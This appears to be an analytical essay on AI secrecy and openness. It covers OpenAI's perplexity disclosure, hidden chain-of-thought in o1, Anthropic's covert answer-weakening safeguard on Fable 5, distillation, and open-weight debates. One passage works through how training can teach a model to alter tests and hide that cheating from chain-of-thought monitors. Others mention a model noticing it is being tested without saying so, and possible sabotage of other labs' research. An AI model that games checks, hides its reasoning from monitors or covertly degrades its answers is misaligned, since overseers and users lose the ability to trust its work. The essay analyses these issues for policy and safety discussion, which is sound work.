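In November 2026 OpenAI cited safety as a reason to disclose internal figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Frontier laboratories usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

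The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads a text it hasn't trained on and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own computer code. The percentages below convert its figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

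| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet predict |

Pachocki fears that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining itself. He thinks models could produce many improvements in quick succession as early as 2027, and that progress in monitoring and controlling models is unlikely to keep pace. He therefore wants developers to agree not to pass a set level until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he proposed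 neither a first limit nor a date.

This is the race argument again, but here it supports disclosure. Developers can't agree to stop at a limit unless each can see how close the others are to it. They can see that without knowing one another's methods, and Pachocki didn't publish any. The GPT-4 report had already included a graph of a similar measure, with computing power scaled so that GPT-4's amount equalled 1. Readers could see the trend without learning how much computing power OpenAI had used.

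Pachocki also separated the competitive concern from the safety one, so readers can disagree with how he weighed them. He wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern.

Disclosure of this kind could backfire. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a mathematical model of competing AI teams to show that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. The figures are therefore more likely to help if an agreement follows their disclosure, and none had followed when Pachocki wrote.

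OpenAI may also have benefited from the essay, which brought it publicity as the more transparent company. If the industry adopts perplexity, it will be using a measure OpenAI knows well. But a common limit would restrict the leading company first and let the others catch up, so the leader has little commercial reason to propose one. No limit exists yet, so OpenAI has given up only some information so far.

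The measure has flaws, several of which Pachocki listed himself. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from other stages of training. Outsiders could not have seen this so clearly before, and a limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress.

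Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, with OpenAI's permission. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argued that OpenAI's decision to publish shows such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, and urged Anthropic to publish its own. That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI admitted that publishing had a drawback, which may be greater for another company. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to wait. It had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi thought securities law might make publishing risky until a quiet period ended on 14 December.

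Most developers can't yet make the comparison that Microsoft made, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores, because the test consists of OpenAI's private code. Publishing the code would not solve the problem, since other developers' models might then be trained on it and get inflated scores. An independent body could keep a test text secret and run every developer's models on it. Anyone could check the purpose of that secrecy, and no developer would profit from it.

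## Hidden reasoning and hidden limits in released models

OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret, but anyone who paid for the model could see everything it wrote in reply. Developers can also hide part of a model's behaviour from its users. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in September 2024, it hid most of the text the model wrote while working out an answer. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without notifying the user. Both companies cited safety, and both restrictions also made it harder for rivals to catch up.

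### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 to reason for longer before answering, which let it solve problems that earlier models couldn't, such as deciphering encrypted messages. Users saw only a summary of its chain of thought. Developers who used o1 in their own software didn't get even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), although they paid for every token of the reasoning.

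Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding o1's reasoning from users. The company had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It also didn't want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought", meaning reasoning it hadn't trained to follow its content rules. As in the GPT-4 report, OpenAI listed safety and competition together without ranking them. Willison thought the competitive reason was that other companies could train their models on o1's reasoning. As a developer who builds on these models, he was unhappy with the decision.

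User experience is the least controversial of the three reasons. *What Is Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can read, is often long and confusing, so it makes sense to separate it from the answer. But a button that opens the full text would also keep the two separate.

### How training can spoil the evidence

Developers monitor a model's chain of thought by having people or software scan it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes such monitoring as one of several layers of defence, along with safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of the code that models write. Monitoring works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

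Suppose a developer trains a model to repair programs and gives it 1 point whenever the repaired program passes its tests. The model learns to pass by altering the tests, and this plan appears in its reasoning. The developer then subtracts 2 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt that fails now scores 0, cheating openly scores −1, and cheating without mentioning it scores 1. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

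A developer that wants to monitor a model's reasoning therefore has a good reason not to train that reasoning to look acceptable. But untrained reasoning may contain offensive or dangerous text that the model leaves out of its answer. If everyone could read that text, complaints and bad publicity would push the developer to clean it up through training. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* gives avoiding this pressure as one of OpenAI's two main motives for hiding the reasoning, along with protecting its competitive advantage.

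The argument is sound about training but weaker as a case for secrecy. OpenAI decides what it trains, so it could show the reasoning and refuse to clean it up. Hiding the text helps by making that refusal easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the company never trains on the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, discloses that technical errors caused the company to train on the chain of thought in a small fraction of episodes. A customer couldn't have discovered this by reading the model's output. To judge whether monitoring still works, outsiders need to know how the developer trained the model as well as what the model wrote.

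### Who could read the reasoning

The pressure to clean up a chain of thought comes mainly from showing it to the public. Showing it to a few outside researchers who had agreed to keep it confidential would create very little pressure. These researchers could look for misconduct that the company's own monitors had missed and check whether the summaries matched the reasoning. OpenAI's safety argument gives no reason to exclude them. Its competitive argument gives some reason, because researchers might leak the text, but a contract and a limit on how much they can copy would reduce that risk.

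Anthropic's card includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute on how well people can monitor Mythos 5's reasoning, so outsiders can contribute to this work without a developer opening everything to the public. Anthropic found the model's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also found internal signs that the model registered it was being tested, even in some cases where its written reasoning didn't mention this.

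Customers also have a safety reason to see a model's reasoning. Anthropic considered whether Fable might sabotage research at another AI company that used it. It thought the company's staff would be fairly likely to notice, either from clumsy actions or from the "visible extended thinking text". Anthropic rated this only a weak protection, and hiding the reasoning completely would weaken it further.

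An accurate summary can partly substitute for a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's summaries for o1 and its successor o3-mini were sometimes wrong, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). A customer who sees only a faulty summary can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or the summary misreported the reasoning.

### What developers show now

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed its full reasoning. Many researchers preferred this because it made the model easier to study and helped users notice when it was going wrong. Within weeks, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning. Competition from R1 may have prompted the change, although OpenAI could show users more detail while leaving the underlying reasoning untrained. But the change suggests that safety hadn't required the company to show so little at first.

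*What Is Reasoning* reports that by 2026, developers of closed models usually hid their models' reasoning and developers of open-weight models revealed it. Developers of open-weight models have little choice, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read whatever it writes.

Because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, developers who build software on them can't send a model's earlier reasoning back to it with the next request. OpenAI's newer programming interface, the Responses API, gets around this by keeping the reasoning on the company's servers. Goedecke, a software developer, complains that OpenAI promotes the interface as faster and easier when its real purpose is to work around the secrecy, though he doesn't object to the secrecy itself. The arrangement also ties customers more closely to OpenAI, since they can't take the stored reasoning to another provider.

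### The two cases against distillation

Some companies worry that rivals will distil their models by training on the models' reasoning. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the responses and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model can pick up abilities that cost the original developer far more to create. Reasoning is useful training data because the answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the chain of thought shows the steps.

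The safety case for preventing distillation is that copies may lack the original's safeguards. Structured access lets a developer vet customers, for example, but such controls don't carry over to a model trained on the original's responses. The original may also refuse dangerous requests, but whoever makes the copy can delete those refusals from the training data. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed distillation among the ways it might help other developers build powerful systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

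The commercial case is that a company that has distilled a model can sell a similar product for less because it didn't pay for most of the research. This harms the original developer even if the copy is safe.

The commercial and safety cases against copying a model often apply to the same copy, but sometimes only one does. If a careful company distilled Claude and added safeguards as strict as Anthropic's, Anthropic would lose customers, but the danger from missing safeguards would largely disappear. If hobbyists copied only Claude's ability to find software flaws and gave the result away, Anthropic would lose little business, but criminals would gain a useful tool. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to create competing AI systems, which fits the commercial case better. A rule written purely for safety would depend on what the copy could do and how well its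 maker safeguarded it.

Outsiders also know little about how much distillation takes place. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, complains that Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distillation without giving enough facts to be fully believable. He suspects, though he acknowledges he is guessing, that companies could stop more of it only by making their own models less useful, and he thinks researchers would be more sympathetic if the companies admitted this. If he's right, developers are already weighing the harm from distillation against their own sales.

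### How Fable 5 weakened its answers

One paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card described a new safeguard for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples of such work were pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare and feed in the training data), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic soon replaced the paragraph, but Willison (2026) had quoted it.

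Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were, and the user wouldn't know. The company listed three methods it might use:

- changing the user's prompt before the model processed it;
- adding steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction;
- applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

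When Anthropic's software detected other sensitive subjects, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

| Subject of the request | What happened at launch | What happened after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answered, and the user was told | No change |
| Attempts at distillation | Opus 4.8 answered, and the user was told | No change |
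| Frontier model development | Fable gave a weaker answer, and the user was not told | Opus 4.8 answers, and the user is told |

The newsletter article *Grounded* counted distillation among the hidden limits, but Anthropic's original paragraph listed it among the visible ones.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A few customers could therefore have felt the effect strongly. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened its responses to 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to send more traffic than average.

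Anthropic disclosed the policy on the day of the release. A careful reader of the card could learn that Fable would deliberately answer some requests badly, but had no way to know which ones.

### The reasons in the system card

Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up AI development, particularly about helping developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. It also argued that using a technical safeguard to enforce its ban on competing models would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

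This is a version of the race argument. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it was uncertain how severe the risks were, and it had written in the February Risk Report that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and less time for governments to prepare. But Anthropic also thought speed might help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. It might also mean that advanced AI arrives while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. A company with these doubts can reasonably choose caution, but the doubts are a weak justification for deceiving customers.

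Other findings in the card weaken the argument further. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, extensively in their own work. The company concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers and that AI hadn't led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A rival probably wouldn't have sped up dramatically either. But a smaller gain could still matter, and a less advanced developer might benefit more than Anthropic did.

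The safeguard was also poorly matched to the stated worry about careless developers. It responded to the subject of a request, so a developer with excellent precautions would have received the same weakened help as one with none.

Anthropic also had a separate safety concern, that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, could undermine research at other AI companies. It noted that the safeguard gave those companies less incentive to use Fable for important work. This is a coherent reason to discourage such use, but the restriction would work better if customers knew about it, since a company that thinks it is getting Fable's full help has no reason to stop relying on it.

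Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one of the card's headings. The phrase may refer only to the rule against building competing models, so it doesn't prove a commercial motive. But it shows that Anthropic's staff classified the measures in terms of competition as well as danger.

### What researchers objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in "an under the table fashion". He wrote that the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating, but he accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and was being consistent. He couldn't accept a model that became less capable without notifying him, which he described as "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used the same visible method for AI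 research, and concluded that the hidden measure had far more to do with the company's competitive position.

His complaint about trust applies well beyond the 0.03% of traffic. Every model sometimes gives poor answers, and a researcher who got bad advice about training a model would normally blame the question or the model's limits. After the disclosure, they also had to wonder whether Anthropic had caused it. A mistaken detection would have been especially hard to notice because the user would have had nothing to report.

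Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had exempted itself. It let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. If the aim was to slow AI down, he argued, the leading laboratory should stop using its top model for such research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other people's. That would answer the charge of inconsistency, but outsiders would have to accept Anthropic's judgement of itself and its competitors.

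Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hinder people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the safeguard was narrow and wouldn't affect most AI research. Researchers couldn't easily test that claim while the safeguard was hidden.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" lent great weight to the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The episode is good evidence that one safety measure also served a commercial purpose, but it is weak evidence about the company's other warnings. The UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview, for instance, are as strong as they were before. But Ball's point was partly about reputation, and he was probably right about that, because a company that uses safety to disguise a self-serving restriction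 makes people less willing to believe its next warning.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more forgiving. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* (2026), he argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. This seems the fairest judgement, because a company may refuse to help its rivals, but paying customers should know when they aren't getting the model's best attempt.

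### The apology and what stayed in place

Anthropic backed down within two days and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one gives them no such feedback, so Anthropic said it could target the safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and block fewer harmless requests by mistake.

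The explanation is plausible, and openness did have a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked while it refined the new system. But people seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can also probe a visible safeguard, and Anthropic still told users when it intervened in those areas. It could also have released Fable later. Hiding the safeguard saved time on the launch, which benefited Anthropic commercially as well as being convenient for customers.

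Under the revised system, Anthropic's apps send requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. The API blocks these requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead. Anthropic recorded the change in the card's list of revisions but removed the three methods and the traffic estimate from the text.

The restriction itself remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic defended it partly by citing its terms of service, which it called standard for the industry. Anthropic also cited national security, saying that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their own chips and erode an American advantage. The original paragraph hadn't mentioned this danger. The danger could justify refusing to help a Chinese chip designer, but it is a poor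 reason to refuse an American university that wants help with a pretraining pipeline. Anthropic can't always tell who is behind an account, which may justify a somewhat broader rule. Still, of the reasons Anthropic gave, the ban on building competing models comes closest to describing whom the restriction affects. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

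Visible limits still cause problems for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that evaluators found Fable refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The safeguards often wrongly flagged science questions as dangerous, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Because Anthropic's system logged each switch, the evaluators could score the tasks Fable completed alone separately from those where Opus 4.8 helped. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable instead, the evaluators would have had no such log and might have reported that Fable was worse at AI research than it was.

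The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable because Anthropic insisted on retaining the data customers sent to the model, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. Three days after the launch, a government order led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic has since relaxed one of the visible limits and, according to the system card for its September release, Fable 5.1, now allows some searches for software vulnerabilities.

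## The opposing claim that openness makes AI safer

Many companies and researchers reject the idea that keeping AI closed protects people. They argue that secrecy hides faults, leaves defenders dependent on a few suppliers and gives those suppliers too much power. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter aimed at American policymakers, says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Advocates of openness also have commercial interests, so their claim needs the same checks as a safety justification for secrecy.

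### How openness could make AI safer

More people can look for faults in a model if they can download it. A customer of a closed model sees only its outputs, whereas someone with the weights can study what happens inside it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that some standard measures used in safety testing need the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and that some commercial interfaces don't supply them. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its user changes it, so a supplier can't secretly weaken its answers the way Anthropic did with Fable 5.

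Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so a hospital can check its software for flaws without sending the code to another company or passing that company's vetting. Microsoft argues in its letter that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. François and colleagues cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which found a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway.

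The third argument is that openness keeps a few companies from holding too much power. If a handful of companies control the best models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who relies on it, and those companies decide who may use AI and at what price. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a 2024 essay. LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes him as saying that open source will ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

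These arguments don't all require developers to publish weights. Outside researchers could find many faults through the kind of controlled access that Shevlane proposed. The argument about power does require publication, because controlled access leaves the developer in control. Defenders need a capable model, but a closed one will do if the developer gives them access and they trust the developer with their code.

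François and colleagues also acknowledge that most closed models come with some safety filters built into the service, whereas a company that deploys an open model has to find and add its own. Several of the co-authors work for Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which all benefit when people use open models.

### Why computer security distrusts secrecy

The case for openness gets much of its authority from computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a good military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. An army that follows Kerckhoffs's principle can lose a cipher machine and still keep its messages secret, as long as the enemy doesn't also have the current key.

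Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain how security specialists came to agree with him. They concede that hiding a design can help, since an attacker must first work out how the system operates. But they argue that relying mainly on secrecy creates a false sense of security and keeps away people who might have found the weaknesses.

The alternative is to invite outsiders to look for flaws, and many companies pay those who report them. The US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through public competitions, in which entrants must publish their full designs and anyone may try to break them. Programmers sum up the idea as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that published code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

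Security specialists still keep some secrets temporarily. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's developer privately and waits before publishing so the developer has time to repair it. Anthropic did something similar when it published hashes of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. But security specialists generally expect flaws to become public eventually, whereas AI developers have rarely said what would end their restrictions.

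Kerckhoffs's principle is an argument against some of the secrecy in AI. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5, for example, relied on people not knowing when it was active, which is the kind of protection Kerckhoffs warned against.

The principle doesn't show that developers should publish weights, though. It concerns how to design a defence, and it lets the owner keep the key secret. Learning how a cipher works doesn't give an enemy a new weapon, but downloading a model that can write attack software does. Hall and colleagues, who write about transparency in general, say security principles don't require anyone to disclose every detail of a system. They also list ways AI differs from ordinary software. How a model works depends on its training data, which may be private, and developers may game a test once its scoring is public.

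Their own case study also illustrates the risk of irreversible publication. Organisations once released data about people, including Netflix viewing histories, with the names removed. Researchers then showed that they could identify some of the people. Open research exposed the fault and organisations became more careful, but nobody could take back the data already published.

### Faults that nobody can patch

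*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined the comparison between AI and computer security a year after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Both sides in the dispute over that model's release had used the comparison. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the usual term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

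Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Attackers gain if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. People of middling ability gain the most, since they can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Defenders gain if the publication helps them find a solution and they can get people to adopt it. Publication favors defenders in software, but less so in other systems. The table compares three of their examples.

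| | Flaw in a program | Flaw in master-key systems | Imitation of a voice by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | A mistake in the code | A way to derive the master key from an ordinary key | People's habit of recognising one another by voice |
| Available defence | A patch, often within weeks | Replacing the whole system | Software that detects fake voices, which might have to monitor calls |
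| How the defence spreads | Often by automatic update | Building by building | Only if people or phone companies change how they handle calls |

The last example comes from a real crime in which someone imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI will often exploit social habits like this one, because it automates things people normally do. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which they say might outweigh the harm.

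Weights raise a further problem because the developer cannot control them after release, as Microsoft concedes in its letter. Suppose someone discovers that an open-weight model will explain how to make a poison if asked in a certain way. The developer can publish a corrected version, and honest users may switch to it, but someone who wants to make the poison will keep using the old one.

Public scrutiny works best for faults that the person running the model wants to fix. A bank, for example, will install a version that no longer leaks its customers' details. Scrutiny is much less effective against abilities that a wrongdoer wants to keep, which are the main concern of developers who withhold models.

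Zuckerberg's essay also distinguished accidental from deliberate harm. According to TIME, he argued that open models would cause less accidental harm because more people could examine them. For deliberate harm, he relied on large organisations to keep smaller wrongdoers in check with their greater computing power. That may work against spammers, since a large email provider can run better models than they can. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because computing power alone doesn't get people vaccinated. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg promised to reduce risks before release without acknowledging how easily users can undo such safeguards.

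Shevlane and Dafoe's argument applies less well to hacking, the danger that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stressed in 2026, because software is the easiest thing for defenders to repair. But repairs take time, and a model that keeps finding new flaws gives attackers more to use while defenders catch up. Biology is a stronger case for caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's reply to Microsoft's letter that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas a defence would take years even in the best case.

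Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would favour attackers as defenders, and wanted developers to settle the question by testing models before release. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they tell us much less about whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it after release, which depends on how quickly hospitals update their software and how many people want to cause harm. The letter's claim that broad access helps defenders is no better supported, since it comes with no measurements.

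### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Critics say the leading AI companies exaggerate dangers so that governments will adopt rules that open rivals can't meet.

In a post on 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture (quoted in DailyAI). He feared that a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control what people see and read. *Regulate Us!*, a discussion thread that reproduces more of the post, names the computer scientist Andrew Ng as another critic who held this view. A month before LeCun's post, the investor Bill Gurley said in a speech that leading companies were spreading a negative message about open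 source because "they know it's their biggest threat" (Fortune, 2023).

The cost of complying with rules could shut out open developers. If certifying a model cost, say, $2 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a university laboratory might have to give up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a complex process would require.

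A rule could also demand something that open developers can't do. For example, a law might require every developer to monitor its users and be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Developers who publish weights couldn't comply, so the law would in effect ban open-weight models without mentioning them. This problem is harder to avoid than the problem of cost, because the requirement follows directly from the concern that released weights can't be recalled.

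The companies' public statements only partly fit the accusation. Altman told American lawmakers in May 2023 that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (quoted by Fortune (2023)). In July 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping wrongdoers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

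An exemption like that would answer much of the objection about cost. But Amodei also wanted to stop large-scale distillation by Chinese companies and to keep advanced chips out of China. Both measures would hinder the companies that make some of the strongest open-weight competitors to Anthropic's models. He has a security reason for both, since he fears that authoritarian governments will use AI for military dominance and repression. His proposals are much narrower than the ban that critics accused Anthropic of wanting, but they would still help the company commercially.

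The accusation was still being made in August 2026, when the investor David Sacks said that Amodei's regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage. Delay is a real drawback of such an agency, whatever Amodei's motives, but it might also prevent harm.

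### Researchers with no company to protect

LeCun addressed his post to three well-known scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder. He accused them of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, which is different from saying that they stood to profit. He also called them exceptions among academics, most of whom he said supported open research. Even if most academics did support it, the exceptions could still be right about the danger.

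Shevlane and Dafoe's paper helps test the accusation that developers use safety to justify secrecy, because they wrote it at Oxford with charitable funding, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, when companies had far less business to protect. Readers can also judge the argument without trusting them, by considering whether a master-key system is harder to repair than a computer program.

Other critics want policies that would hurt the closed developers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, responded to a 2026 essay by Zuckerberg by calling on governments to help pause advanced AI development (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first companies affected, so his proposal is unlikely to be an attempt to protect their profits.

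Some people without an AI company to protect also argue for more transparency. Hall and colleagues, at New York University, note that AI developers are largely absent from those calling for it. Academics have their own interest in transparency, since they need access to models for their research, but neither the case for openness nor the fear of open weights depends on claims by companies that benefit.

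### Openwashing and the limits of openness

In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) dispute the assumption, common among advocates of openness, that publishing a model spreads power. They examined what goes into AI, including models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They found that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation, and let people reuse and extend them. But openness alone doesn't change who controls the other inputs, and they argue that large companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase their power.

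Openness reduces dependence on model developers but may increase dependence on cloud companies. For example, a small firm might download a free model and rent the chips to run it from Microsoft or Amazon. The firm would still have more choice than before, because it could move the model to another cloud provider.

Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, distinguish what a developer publishes from what people can do with it and what they gain. They imagine an organisation that publishes a language model for a minority dialect, with its training data and a permissive licence. The speakers may not know that they can alter the model, or may lack the money to maintain it. The release would pass most tests of openness but give the community little independence. Similarly, people can look for faults in published weights only if they have the time and equipment.

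Developers can also mislead people about what they have released by openwashing, which means calling a model open while withholding the parts that the word implies. Meta described Llama 2 as open source in 2023. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejected the label because Meta restricted how people could use the model. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. That condition affected only a few very large companies, so it was probably meant for Meta's rivals and did nothing for safety.

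Most people could still download and examine Llama 2, so the misleading label didn't remove the safety benefits of having the weights. The missing training data matters more to safety researchers, who may need it to find out why a model behaves as it does. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* criticised the AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded in 2023 to promote open and safe AI. It argued that companies calling for openness should also be open about their labour practices and their use of people's data. Within a day of the group's launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion photographs from Facebook and Instagram.

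### Meta's changes of position

Meta's view of openness has changed, which makes it a good test of whether a company's view follows the evidence. In the July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg said open models were safer and that closed developers had a conflict of interest because they made money by selling access. He was fairly candid about one of his own interests, which was to keep another company from controlling AI the way Apple controlled its platform. *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) includes his complaint that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build there. He also wanted Llama to become the industry standard, which he said meant keeping it open "generation after generation".

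But he said little about how Meta would make money from AI, as the writer M.G. Siegler pointed out. Meta earned its money from advertising and didn't depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it less than giving away its models would have cost OpenAI. Releasing Llama for free also put pressure on competitors that charged for access.

A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 note about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he raised a concern about competitors before safety when he spoke about the subject that day. He added that Meta had never published everything and would continue to publish some of its work.

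In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark and kept its weights private. By late July, Zuckerberg was defending wide access again. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he described broadly available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. On 10 August, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

These positions can be consistent. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta would test its models for serious dangers before releasing them, and a company that tests each model may well release one and withhold another. Models also became much more capable between 2024 and 2026. If Muse Spark had failed a test that Muse Glimmer passed, Meta would have a good safety reason for treating them differently.

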